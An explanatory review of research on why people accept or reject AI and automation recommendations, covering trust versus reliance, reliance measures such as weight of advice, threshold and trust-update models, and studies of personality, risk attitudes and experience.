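# How personality, attitudes to risk, stress and fatigue affect whether people accept AI recommendations

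## What it means to accept an AI recommendation

An AI recommendation is any output that a person can act on or disregard, such as a suggested diagnosis, a route, a price or an answer from a chatbot. Accepting it means acting on it, in full or in part. In the era of autopilots and automated factory controls, researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, began asking why operators accept or reject automated help. Computer scientists have since taken up the question, as have psychologists who study advice. Whether people accept a recommendation depends partly on how accurate the machine is and how it presents its advice, and partly on their personality, their attitudes to risk, and how stressed or tired they are at the time.

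Pearson and colleagues (2016) asked 126 people to choose a route for a convoy when an automated tool and a human source recommended different ones. If two people, Ruth and Omar, saw the same recommendations at this task, and Ruth took the tool's route while Omar took the human's, their choices alone would not show that Ruth trusted the tool and Omar did not. Ruth might have doubts about the tool but no time to compare the routes. Omar might think the tool very good but happen to know the road. Or he might be at the end of a long shift, and would have chosen differently that morning.

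### Trust and reliance

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output, whatever one says or feels about the system. Trust in an AI system is the belief or feeling that one can depend on it. In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust between people as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, and this definition also applies quite well to machines. Someone who recalculates every figure a program produces is not exposed to its mistakes and has little need to trust it.

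Most studies of the subject build on *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which uses a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs lead to attitudes, then intentions, then behaviour. Ruth, for example, might believe that the tool picks good routes because she has seen it do so before. That belief might lead to an attitude, the feeling that she can depend on the tool, and this is the stage where Lee and See place trust. She would then form the intention to use the tool's route, and entering the route would be the behaviour, which they call reliance.

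An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it but still not do so, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence can also change how people use a machine without changing what they think of it. Lee and See therefore write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance.

Lee and See also distinguish how much people trust a machine from how well that trust matches what it can do. Trust is well calibrated when it matches the machine's capabilities, while overtrust exceeds them and distrust falls short of them. Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of distrust comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated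 controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

Later measurements support the distinction between trust and reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had recorded both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Individual experiments vary considerably around that average. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites one experiment that found a strong relationship and others in which stated trust and behaviour clearly differed. In one of these, participants answered comprehension questions with the help of a conversational bot, and their reported trust differed so much from their behaviour that the researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

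One likely reason is that a questionnaire usually asks for an overall impression of a system, while people decide whether to rely on it case by case. Behaviour doesn't reliably indicate trust either. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) points out that two people can make the same decision to rely on a system when only one of them thinks it trustworthy. A study therefore can't show whether people decided differently by measuring only stated trust, or why they did by measuring only decisions.

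Lee and See wrote about autopilots and process control, long before chatbots, but a recent model for current AI systems keeps the order of their chain. In *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, Alarcon and Capiola (2025) propose that individual differences and perceptions of the system come first, followed by attitudes and then behaviour. They add that trust is only one of the attitudes that affect whether people use a system.

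### Traits, states and the three layers of trust

A trait is a characteristic that stays fairly stable over months or years, such as a habit of worrying. A state is a condition that changes over minutes or days, such as fatigue or stress. A trait may explain why Omar generally prefers human advice to machine advice, but if he prefers it only when he is exhausted, a state explains his choice.

In 2015, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir combined both kinds of influence in one model, after reviewing 127 studies of people working with automated systems. The studies dated from 2002 to 2013, so none involved a modern chatbot. Their model divides trust into three layers.

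*Dispositional trust* is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which exists before they encounter a particular system. *Trust in automated vehicles* lists age, gender, culture and personality among the influences on it. Other researchers call nearly the same tendency the propensity to trust and measure it with short questionnaires.

*Situational trust* is specific to one occasion. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* divides the sources of this trust into internal ones, such as mood, engagement and fatigue, and external ones, such as the environment and the system's features.

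*Learned trust* comes from what a person knows about the particular system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* divides it into initial learned trust, which a person has before first using the system, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during use. Reputation can affect initial learned trust. Experience with similar machines also affects trust. Lee and See cite a 1996 study by Riley in which pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did.

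The layers do not correspond exactly to traits and states. Dispositional trust is a trait. Situational trust depends on states but also on conditions outside the person, such as bad weather on the road, so a "situational" effect in a paper may not come from stress or tiredness. Learned trust is neither a trait nor a state, because it comes from a person's history with the machine. If the tool sent Omar down a blocked road yesterday, his refusal today may have nothing to do with his personality or his sleep. To isolate the effect of a trait or a state, an experimenter has to give everyone the same history with the system, or at least measure how their histories differ.

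The balance between the layers also changes over time. Drawing on research into trust between people, Lee and See expect a person's general disposition to trust to matter most when the situation is ambiguous, and to matter less as the relationship develops. Disposition may therefore have more influence in a twenty-minute experiment with an unfamiliar system than it would after a month of daily use.

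### Measuring what people do with advice

In most experiments, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI system's advice, and then gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI well, and 20 of them used a sequence like this.

The simplest measure is agreement, the share of final answers that match the advice. Switching is limited to cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the advice, and is the share of those cases in which the participant then adopted the system's answer. If Ruth initially disagrees with a system on 30 questions and then adopts its answer on 12 of them, her switching rate is 40%.

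Neither number takes account of whether the advice was right. Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means following the right advice and rejecting the wrong. For a yes-or-no question, the informative cases are those where the first answer and the advice conflict:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Result |
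|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance: the person accepts a correction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance: the person rejects an error |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

How often people agree with an AI can be a misleading measure of how well they use it. Suppose two doctors each check 100 X-rays for a fracture with help from an AI system that is right on 80 and wrong on 20. The first doctor follows all 80 correct recommendations and rejects all 20 errors. Her agreement rate is 80%, and all her final answers are correct. The second doctor follows 60 of the correct recommendations, rejects the other 20, and follows all 20 errors. His agreement rate is also 80%, but only 60 of his answers are correct. The agreement rate alone doesn't show that he both overrelies and underrelies on the AI.

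The first doctor might have reached every answer by herself without looking at the advice. An expert who is always right will agree with this system 80% of the time even if she never sees its advice. Raees and Papangelis report that Schemmer and colleagues made the same objection in 2023, arguing that final answers alone can't distinguish people who judge the advice well from people whose own answers happen to match it. Recording people's answers before they see the advice solves much of this problem. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that use these first answers: how often people who start out wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the advice is wrong.

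Researchers calculate overreliance in different ways. Some measure the share of wrong recommendations that a participant ends up following. Others count only the cases in which the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one, and divide by all the cases of initial disagreement. For example, a participant might receive 20 wrong recommendations. On 12, she had already made the same mistake and keeps her answer. On the other eight, she was initially right but switches to the wrong answer on two. By the first measure, she followed 14 of the 20, or 70%. If she initially disagreed with the system on 30 questions in all, the second measure gives 2 out of 30, or about 7%. Overreliance rates from two papers are comparable only if the researchers calculated them in the same way.

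When the answer is a number, people can also meet the advice partway. Researchers then use the weight of advice, or WOA, which expresses how far a person moves from the first estimate towards the advice as a share of the distance between them:

WOA = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first estimates a price at 100, the system recommends 140, and the person settles on 120. The person has moved 20 of the 40 between the first estimate and the advice, so the weight of advice (WOA) is 20/40 = 0.5. A value of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and a value of 1 means the person adopted it completely. Someone who overshoots the advice scores above 1, and someone who moves away from it scores below 0. If the first estimate already equals the advice, the formula divides by zero, so the case is left out of the analysis.

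Like agreement, WOA does not measure whether the person was right to follow the advice. The person in the example should have fully adopted the advice if the true price is 140, kept their original estimate if it is 100, and settled halfway, as they did, if it is 120. A higher WOA is better only where the advice is more accurate than the person's own estimate, which researchers have to check separately.

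Real decisions often don't fit any of these measures. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) criticises experiments that force clinicians to accept or reject a whole recommendation. A clinician may follow only some parts of a treatment recommendation, depending on how urgent the case is. Even a wrong diagnosis from an AI system might prompt a doctor to order a test that helps the patient. Research on chatbots has the same difficulty, because their answers are often long and partly right, and there may be no single correct answer to score against. Most of the precise figures on reliance come from much more clear-cut tasks.

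### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to rely less on an algorithm than on a human whose advice is no better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey made the term well known in 2015 with a paper on people who avoid algorithms after seeing them err. *Algorithm appreciation* is the opposite tendency, to rely more on an algorithm than on a human whose advice is no worse. Logg, Minson and Moore reported it in 2019.

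Both terms describe how someone treats an algorithm's advice compared with a human's. Omar's choice of the human's route would count as algorithm aversion only if the human was no better than the tool at picking routes. Neither term describes how well someone uses advice. A person can give an algorithm more weight than an equally good human and still give it too little, because people may discount advice from both.

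*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It does not depend on a comparison with a human adviser. Automation bias can lead to overreliance, but so can a lack of knowledge, because a person may check the advice carefully and still be unable to spot the error.

### How to read a correlation

Studies of personality, stress and fatigue often report their results as correlations. The correlation coefficient, r, describes how closely two measurements go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose people fill in a personality questionnaire and then take advice from an AI system. A positive r means that people with higher scores tend to rely on the system more, and a negative r means that they tend to rely on it less. An r of 0 means that the score and reliance have no straight-line relation.

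Squaring r gives the variance explained, written R². Variance is a measure of how widely people differ from one another, and R² is the share of those differences that the measured factor accounts for. With r = 0.3 the calculation is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%. The other 91% goes with everything else, including errors of measurement. Squaring makes modest correlations look small very quickly, so it helps to have another way of picturing them. Pick two people at random and ask how often the one with the higher trait score is also the one who relies more. Pure chance would give 50%. If both measurements follow a bell curve, the figures are these:

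| r | Variance explained (R²) | Higher scorer also relies more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% of pairs |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% of pairs |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% of pairs |
| 0.7 | 49% | 75% of pairs |

An r of 0.3 describes a real tendency across a large group, but it is a poor basis for predicting what one person will do. When researchers put several factors into one analysis, R² is the share of the variation that all of them explain together. The factors' separate shares do not add up to this total if the factors overlap, as anxiety and a dislike of uncertainty may well do.

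Correlations also show how stable a trait is over time. Lee and See cite psychologist Julian Rotter's questionnaire on trust in other people, where scores from two sittings seven months apart had a correlation of 0.56. People's rankings stayed broadly similar, but with a good deal of movement.

A correlation across people cannot by itself establish a cause, and it does not show how any one person changes. If tired employees follow AI advice more often than rested ones, tiredness may be the cause, or the tired employees may have harder jobs and need more help. To learn how fatigue affects decisions, an experimenter would have to compare the same person rested and tired, or randomly assign people to sleep or stay awake.

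## How expectations, thresholds and experience produce a decision

Ann and Ben process insurance claims with an AI system that recommends whether to pay each one. Ann expects the system to be right 70% of the time and Ben expects 85%, yet they follow it equally often because Ben also demands more of it. Ann is inclined to follow any system that she expects to be right more than 60% of the time, whereas Ben's threshold is 75%.

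Their decisions depend on two quantities. One is the performance a person expects from the system, written q, which here is the chance that a recommendation is right. The other is the trust threshold, written τ (the Greek letter tau), which is the performance the person must expect before relying on the system. A simple formula turns them into a probability of acceptance:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(q − τ)))

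The formula describes an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve. When q equals τ, the person accepts half the time. The probability of accepting climbs towards 100% as q rises above τ and drops towards zero as q falls below it. k sets how steep the curve is. With a very large k, a person accepts almost every time q is even slightly above τ, and with a small k the decisions are more haphazard.

Suppose k is 20 for both Ann and Ben. Each expects 0.10 more than the threshold requires, so the exponent is −20 × 0.10 = −2. Since exp(−2) is about 0.135, each accepts with probability 1/1.135, or 88%. Then their employer publishes an audit showing that the system is right 80% of the time:

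| | Expected accuracy (q) | Threshold (τ) | q − τ | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann before the audit | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 88% |
| Ben before the audit | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 88% |
| Ann after the audit | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 98% |
| Ben after the audit | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 73% |

After the same news, Ann accepts more of the system's recommendations and Ben accepts fewer. Although they now agree about the system, their behavior differs more than it did when they disagreed.

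Ben's high threshold may be right. If he would decide 75% of claims correctly by himself, and all errors are equally bad, his threshold should be 75%. If he would get only 60% right, the same threshold leads him to reject advice that would have helped him.

A change in k can also look like a change in trust. If Ann's k fell from 20 to 5, her original 88% would fall to 62%, even though her expectation and threshold had not changed. Stress or tiredness could in principle alter any of the three numbers. To tell which one changed, a researcher has to record what people expect before each decision as well as what they decide.

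### Measuring expectations and thresholds separately

Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues (2021), in *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence*, did this with an investment game. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and analysed the decisions of 103 of them. Each person played four games of 24 rounds, with a new fund manager for each game. Two managers were human, and players saw a first name and a silhouette for each. The other two were algorithms with names of two letters and two numbers.

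In every round, the player forecast the fund's return on a slider running from −6% to +6%, with a bonus for coming close, and then chose whether to invest. The return then appeared on the screen. Players who had invested won or lost that number of tokens, while those who had not invested won and lost nothing.

The human managers' returns came from real people who had picked stocks in an earlier experiment. The researchers paired each human manager with an algorithmic one that had nearly identical returns (correlation above 0.97) and never showed the two one after the other. Since the two kinds of manager performed equally well, a player who treated them differently was reacting to something other than their results.

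For each player, the researchers subtracted the share of rounds in which the player invested with humans from the share in which the player invested with algorithms. The two shares hardly differed on average. The researchers classed 45 players as averse to algorithms because they invested with them less often than with humans, and 46 as appreciative because they invested with them more often. The other 12 showed no difference.

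Some of the 91 players who counted as averse or appreciative probably had no real preference. Each player met each kind of manager for 48 rounds, so one extra investment with an algorithm was enough to count as appreciative. The scores had a standard deviation, a measure of their typical spread, of 11.4 percentage points, or between five and six rounds out of 48. If players had tossed a coin in every round, the standard deviation would have been about 10 points. Chance had less influence on the real players, because their forecasts guided their choices.

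The forecasts gave the researchers a direct measure of expectations. Thresholds took more work. For each player they fitted two logistic curves, one for human managers and one for algorithms, showing how likely the player was to invest at each forecast. The threshold was the forecast at which the curve crossed 50%. If a player was equally likely to invest or stay out when she expected 0.2% from a human and 0.7% from an algorithm, her thresholds differed by half a percentage point. (Someone who wanted only to earn the most tokens would have invested whenever the forecast was above zero, whoever managed the fund.)

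Differences in expectations explained 18% of the variance in how players treated algorithms compared with humans, and differences in thresholds explained 47%. Together they explained 66%, almost exactly the sum of the two, because the correlation between them was only 0.002. Players who expected less of algorithms than of humans were no more likely to set a higher threshold for them. Players with both low expectations and a high threshold for algorithms were somewhat more averse to them than the separate effects would suggest, and including this interaction raised the total to 70%.

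It is less certain that thresholds matter more than expectations. Excluding one unusual player raised the share explained by expectations from 18% to 31%. In an analysis of both factors together, dropping a single outlier again brought their effects much closer together.

The researchers calculated the thresholds from the same investment decisions they were trying to explain. A player who invests more readily with algorithms at any given forecast will therefore have a lower estimated threshold for algorithms almost by definition. This means the 66% shows how a preference divides into two parts, not how well it could have been predicted beforehand. Questionnaire answers explained much less of the preference. Players who rated computers as more trustworthy did favour the algorithms more, but the correlation of 0.25 corresponds to about 6% of the variance. Age, education, gender and smartphone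 use had no reliable relation to the preference.

### Disappointment and first encounters

Some of the differences in expectations came from how players revised their forecasts from round to round. After seeing a return, players moved their next forecast about 60% of the way from what they had expected to what they got. When an algorithm did worse than expected, the more averse players lowered their forecasts further than they did for a human, and appreciative players lowered theirs less. Fenneman and colleagues found no such difference when an algorithm did better than expected. They had predicted this asymmetry from earlier work on the perfect automation schema, the belief that machines perform almost flawlessly. The effect in any one round was small, about 0.07 percentage points on the 12-point slider for a player one standard deviation more averse than average, but it could recur over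 many rounds.

The order of the games mattered too. Players whose first manager was an algorithm later invested 6.9 points more with algorithms than with humans, while those who started with a human invested 3.3 points less with algorithms. This gap of about 10 points is nearly as large as the spread across the whole sample. Players set lower thresholds for whichever kind of manager they had met first, and this accounted for most of the effect. The researchers suggest that players came to see the first kind of manager as normal, so a different kind felt more uncertain. They had not predicted this result, so it needs to be replicated. But players did not choose which manager came first, so the gap is hard to attribute to personality.

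The order of the games alone shifted the players' thresholds within about half an hour, and Fenneman and colleagues conclude that thresholds depend at least partly on a person's earlier experiences. A threshold may therefore not be a fixed trait. They also point out that familiarity could have opposing effects. More time with an imperfect algorithm may lower a person's threshold, but it may also lower their expectations because they see more errors.

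After the games, the players also did a paid task that measured how much risk they would take. Risk aversion had no statistically reliable relation to the preference for humans or algorithms (r = −0.15). With 103 people, the data are compatible with any true correlation between about −0.33 and +0.04, so a modest link remains possible. The design would also have hidden some effects of caution. Both kinds of manager had the same ups and downs, so a cautious player had reason to invest less with both, and subtracting one investment rate from the other would have removed this effect. The result therefore leaves open whether cautious people accept fewer recommendations overall, which other experiments have tested more directly.

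The sample was two-thirds male, and everyone in it worked online, so they may have been unusually comfortable with algorithms. They did one task in one sitting for about $4.60, so the study cannot show whether anyone's threshold would be the same a month later. The players also couldn't pick stocks themselves. In most work with AI, people can fall back on their own judgement, and their confidence in it affects how much they demand of the AI. The algorithms in the 2021 study were just names on a screen that produced returns, and they couldn't explain their choices or answer questions.

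### A rule for learning from successes and failures

Most early studies of trust in machines measured it only once, usually at the end of an experiment. To follow how it changes, some researchers ask people to rate their trust after every trial, and then look for a rule that reproduces the ratings. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed one that needs only two running totals. The first, α, stands for favourable experience with the machine and the second, β, for unfavourable experience. Predicted trust is the favourable share of the total:

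trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds wₛ to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. The starting values of α and β represent the person's initial attitude, and all four numbers can differ between people.

Suppose someone starts with α = 60 and β = 40, which gives a trust of 0.60, and that a success adds 20 to α and a failure adds 50 to β. One success would raise trust to 80/120, or 0.67. If the first outcome were a failure instead, trust would fall to 60/150, or 0.40. Much later, the same person might have α = 600 and β = 400. Trust is again 0.60, but a success would raise it only to 0.61 and a failure would lower it only to 0.57. Under this rule, trust changes less as experience accumulates, so an early failure lowers it far more than a late one.

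If the machine's reliability r stays constant, trust eventually settles at

r·wₛ / (r·wₛ + (1 − r)·w_f)

For a machine that is right 80% of the time, this person ends up at 16/(16 + 10), or about 0.62. Someone who weighted successes and failures equally would end up at 0.80. Two people who weight failures differently can therefore watch the same machine indefinitely and still disagree about it.

Guo and Yang tested the rule on ratings from 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task. The participants steered four drones while watching for threats, with alerts from a detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. For most participants, failures had a larger weight than successes. When the model had a person's first ten ratings and one from every tenth trial after that, its predictions were typically off by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

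### Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers

The rule didn't fit everyone. Some people's ratings changed too erratically for it to predict, and four participants reported almost no trust throughout. Guo and Yang therefore sorted the participants with k-means clustering, which groups people who are similar on chosen measures. The measures were the size of the model's errors for each person and the person's average trust, on a logarithmic scale that makes ratings close to zero stand out. Three groups described the data well, and adding a fourth improved the fit little.

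The *Bayesian decision makers* behaved as the rule predicts. Their trust rose when the machine succeeded, fell when it failed, and gradually settled. *Oscillators* reported trust that swung widely throughout. *Disbelievers* reported low trust whatever the machine did.

The names suggest more than the method can show. "Bayesian" normally describes someone who updates beliefs according to the laws of probability, but here it means only that the person's ratings closely follow the model's rule. That rule allows failures to count two or three times as much as successes. The oscillators are the people for whom the model worked badly. Some may really have had changeable feelings about the machine, and others may have used the slider carelessly.

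The same three groups have appeared in other studies, though these came from the same laboratory and used much the same method. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) had 45 people search 100 simulated houses with a drone that advised them when to send in an armoured robot first. The robot protected the searching soldier but took extra time. Disbelievers in this study had lower expectations of automation than the other two groups and were less extraverted than the oscillators.

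Chung and Yang (2024) ran a larger test, reported in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*. In a surveillance task like the earlier one, 130 people worked with a detector that was right only 62% to 70% of the time. Clustering sorted them into 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators. The proportions of each type did not differ reliably across that narrow range of accuracy. Other research groups, using different measures, have found two types instead of three. McMahon and colleagues distinguished people who tended to follow a robot's recommendations from people who tended not to, and Liu and colleagues separated confident from sceptical users of automated cars.

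Chung and Yang estimated that, across all 130 people, a failure counted for more than a success (2.57 against 1.64). This imbalance came from the disbelievers, for whom a failure counted about 15 times as much as a success (6.48 against 0.43). Oscillators also gave failures more weight, though both of their weights were tiny (0.07 against 0.04). The Bayesian decision makers gave failures slightly less weight than successes (1.88 against 2.21). The common claim that people punish machines for errors more than they reward them for successes therefore held, on average, only for the disbelievers and oscillators, who together made up 30% of the participants.

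Disbelievers also acted on their doubts. They accepted the detector's result without checking it on 18% of trials, compared with 42% for the Bayesian decision makers, and looked at the images on 78% of trials, compared with 51%. Checking took time away from the other half of the task, keeping a drifting circle on target with a joystick. Disbelievers scored about 560 on this tracking task, compared with 695 for the Bayesian decision makers, and did no better at spotting threats, perhaps because they answered more slowly. Their distrust was reasonable enough, since the detector was wrong on about a third of trials, but acting on it lowered their total scores.

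People who have just seen a machine err may also take less notice of its next recommendation. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, found that most of the apparent reaction to errors was a lasting difference between people. Participants changed their beliefs on 10.7% of the tasks that followed an obvious mistake by the AI, and on 22.0% of other tasks. But a mistake counted as obvious when the advice contradicted a belief that the participant already held very firmly and hardly changed, so these mistakes were mostly recorded for people who rarely changed their minds anyway. Adjusting for differences between participants, the round and the recommendation shrank the gap from 11 percentage points to less than one, which could have been chance. A small drop remained on one of the experiment's other two measures.

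### Predicting a person's type

If a short questionnaire could identify disbelievers and oscillators, a designer might adjust the system before they used it. Chung and Yang measured 28 characteristics before their experiment and found that the three groups differed on seven. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic, meaning prone to worry and other negative feelings. They also tended to expect automation to help them less and to be further from perfect. Oscillators scored higher on positive mood, extraversion, intellect (wide interests and imagination) and masculinity, which in this questionnaire means support for traditional gender roles. A general propensity to trust machines was not among the seven, though one might expect it to matter most.

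Testing 28 characteristics at the usual 5% significance threshold would produce one or two apparent differences by chance. Seven appeared, so some are probably real. But no single difference remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, and the description of the oscillator is based on 14 people.

The researchers used the seven characteristics to build a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in a predicted type. It was correct for 70% of people. Always guessing "Bayesian decision maker" would have been just as accurate, since 91 of the 130 people belonged to that group.

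Unlike the constant guess, the tree identified 88% of the disbelievers and all the oscillators, 36 people in total. But its overall accuracy was 70%, so it must also have misclassified 36 of the 91 Bayesian decision makers. A system that relied on the tree would therefore give special treatment to about as many people who didn't need it as people who did. The tree would probably do worse with new people, because the percentages match counts among all 130 participants, most of whom supplied the data used to build it.

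A more recent study gives further reason for caution about sorting people into types. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 decisions by 240 people who had used AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After learning whether the AI had been right, each person reported how likely it was to be right in future. In 67% of cases the report did not change. On average, people seemed to revise their beliefs about half as much as a Bayesian calculation would require, but that average included the unchanged reports. When reports did change, the revisions were nearly as large as the calculation required.

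Biswas and colleagues stress that people may change their minds without moving the slider, because they may round their answers or not bother to report small changes. Still, the participants whose reports never moved finished with a less accurate idea of the AI's performance than everyone else. Neither their knowledge of AI, nor how much they enjoy thinking hard, nor their propensity to trust machines predicted which sequences of reports would stay flat. Many people were also unresponsive on one task and responsive on another, which suggests that unresponsiveness is not a fixed trait. The best predictor of whether a report would change was how far the outcome was from what the person expected, with larger gaps making a change more likely.

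The researchers also tried to match each sequence of ten reports to one of 18 learning rules. The most common match was no change, followed by a rule in which successes and failures have different effects. When they tested the method on simulated people whose rule they knew, it correctly identified the no-change rule 60% of the time, the rule with different effects 40% of the time, and several others less than 20% of the time. A system that had to classify a new user after ten recommendations would therefore often be wrong. Guo and Yang's types are based on 100 ratings from each person, which is much stronger evidence.

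### When nobody reveals the right answer

In the drone studies and the investment game, people learned immediately whether the machine had done well, but chatbot users often never find out. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much this matters in four experiments with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Participants answered two-option reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an adviser, and could then change their answers. The researchers instructed some advisers to argue for the right answer every time and others for the wrong one.

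Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned to tell the advisers apart, adopting a reliably helpful adviser's answer 67% of the time and a reliably unhelpful one's 21% of the time. Without feedback, they adopted the helpful adviser's answer 38% of the time and the unhelpful one's 48% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. In the formula, q stays at its starting value unless something shows the person how accurate the system is. That starting value tended to be high, as participants relied considerably on the advisers in the early conversations and did so less only when they saw evidence of errors.

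In the first experiment, with 123 students, the threshold for accepting advice fell although the adviser stayed the same. By the fourth conversation, students with an unhelpful adviser were adopting its answer only 35% of the time when it disagreed with them. In the fifth, they did so 61% of the time. The researchers had chosen a final question on which each student was unsure. The students' average confidence in their initial answer was 21%, compared with 91% on the earlier questions. People with little confidence in their own answer have a lower threshold for accepting advice. Following the adviser was still a poor decision, because on a question with two options, an adviser that has been wrong four times out of four is a reason to choose the option it rejects.

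In another of the experiments, participants adopted the answers of language models 83% of the time and those of human advisers 65% of the time. Five years earlier, Fenneman and colleagues had found no overall preference for algorithms or humans. Attitudes may have changed since then, but the systems also differed. The fund algorithms did not communicate with participants, whereas the language models gave arguments for their answers in conversation. Jones and colleagues found that such conversations were much more persuasive than simply stating the answer.

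### From one session to several weeks

All these experiments lasted about an hour. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, Chacón Hiriart, Kausel and Reyes Torres (2022) ran two studies in which 401 participants made financial predictions for 18 days in their everyday lives, with advice from either a human or an algorithm. When the advice was inaccurate, people used it less if it came from an algorithm, although the human advice was just as bad.

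This penalty followed a logarithmic curve, which is steep at first and then flattens, so the change between day 1 and day 2 is as large as the change between day 8 and day 16. Guo and Yang's rule has the same general shape, because each new success or failure counts for less as experience accumulates. Chacón Hiriart and colleagues conclude that first impressions are crucial, and that an inaccurate algorithm is more likely to gain a bad reputation than an equally inaccurate person. Errors in the first few days after a system is introduced at work would then do more damage than the same errors a fortnight later.

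Early errors don't always have that effect. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study by Kahr and colleagues of logistics professionals who used an AI system in their work. The professionals' trust grew over time even though they recognised the system's imperfections. Their trust depended on the system's transparency, consistency and performance, and on their own values.

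## The general tendency to trust machines

People's trust in a machine before they use it comes partly from their propensity to trust, which is their general tendency to trust machines. If a few questions could measure this tendency, a designer or employer might be able to predict who will accept an AI system's recommendations.

### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers have several questionnaires to choose from, and they measure different things. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, gave the main ones to 475 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Respondents rated how far they agreed with statements like these:

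| Questionnaire | What it measures | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity to Trust Machines (2013) | A general inclination to trust machines | "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to" |
| Complacency Potential Rating Scale (early 1990s) | Confidence in particular technologies | "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller" |
| Perfect automation schema: high expectations | A belief that automation performs almost flawlessly | "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions" |
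| Perfect automation schema: all-or-none beliefs | A belief that automation either works perfectly or not at all | "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken" |

The propensity questionnaire is the most general, with six statements that name no particular technology. One, "For the most part, I distrust machines", is scored in reverse, so someone who agrees with every statement does not get the top score.

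The two parts of the perfect automation schema, high expectations and all-or-none beliefs, are only weakly related. One person may expect a translation program to be nearly perfect and still forgive it a badly translated menu, while someone who expects much less may delete the program after the same mistake. In the study that introduced the two-part measure, only all-or-none beliefs predicted how far trust fell after an error. High expectations are more closely connected with how much people trust automation in general. *Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019) cites three studies in which people with higher expectations trusted automation more.

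Complacency means checking an automated system less than one should. The older complacency questionnaire mostly measures trust in various devices, and its references to video recorders and library card catalogues are dated. Merritt and colleagues argue that complacency is a matter of attention. In one experiment they cite, operators with several tasks were most complacent about a consistently reliable system, but when they had only one task, the system's reliability made no difference. Eye-tracking studies have found that operators who miss a machine's errors spend less time looking at the part of the screen that shows what the machine is doing.

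Merritt and colleagues therefore wrote ten new statements, many of them about being busy. The answers fell into two groups. The *Alleviating Workload* statements concern using automation to reduce a heavy workload, and the *Monitoring* statements concern whether the automation is worth monitoring. Respondents then read about situations in which they would be busy while an automated system was running, and said how often they would check it.

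Only the Monitoring statements predicted these answers. People with a more relaxed attitude to monitoring said they would check less often (a correlation of 0.42, which explains about 18% of the variance). The link remained after the researchers accounted for all the other questionnaires, including propensity to trust. Trusting machines and leaving them unchecked are therefore partly separate tendencies. A nurse with a dozen patients, for example, may doubt a monitoring system but rarely have time to check it.

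However, the respondents in this survey did not monitor anything and only said what they would do, a few minutes after giving their opinions about monitoring.

### Why the tendency should matter most at the start

Lee and See expected a person's general disposition to trust to matter less as the person gets to know a system. Guo and Yang's rule shows how quickly this could happen, because each new outcome reduces the influence of the person's initial trust. Suppose Maya starts with α = 80 and β = 20, while Tom, who is more suspicious of machines, starts with α = 40 and β = 60. They watch the same machine, which is right 80% of the time. Each success adds 20 to their α, and each failure adds 20 to their β.

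| | Maya's trust | Tom's trust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After 10 outcomes | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| After 100 outcomes | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |

Maya and Tom end up agreeing because both see every outcome and give successes and failures the same weight. If they never found out whether the machine was right, neither total would change and the difference would stay at 0.40. Propensity may therefore matter for longer among chatbot users, who often never learn whether an answer was correct, than it did among operators who could see their machines fail. This prediction follows from the rule but has not yet been confirmed.

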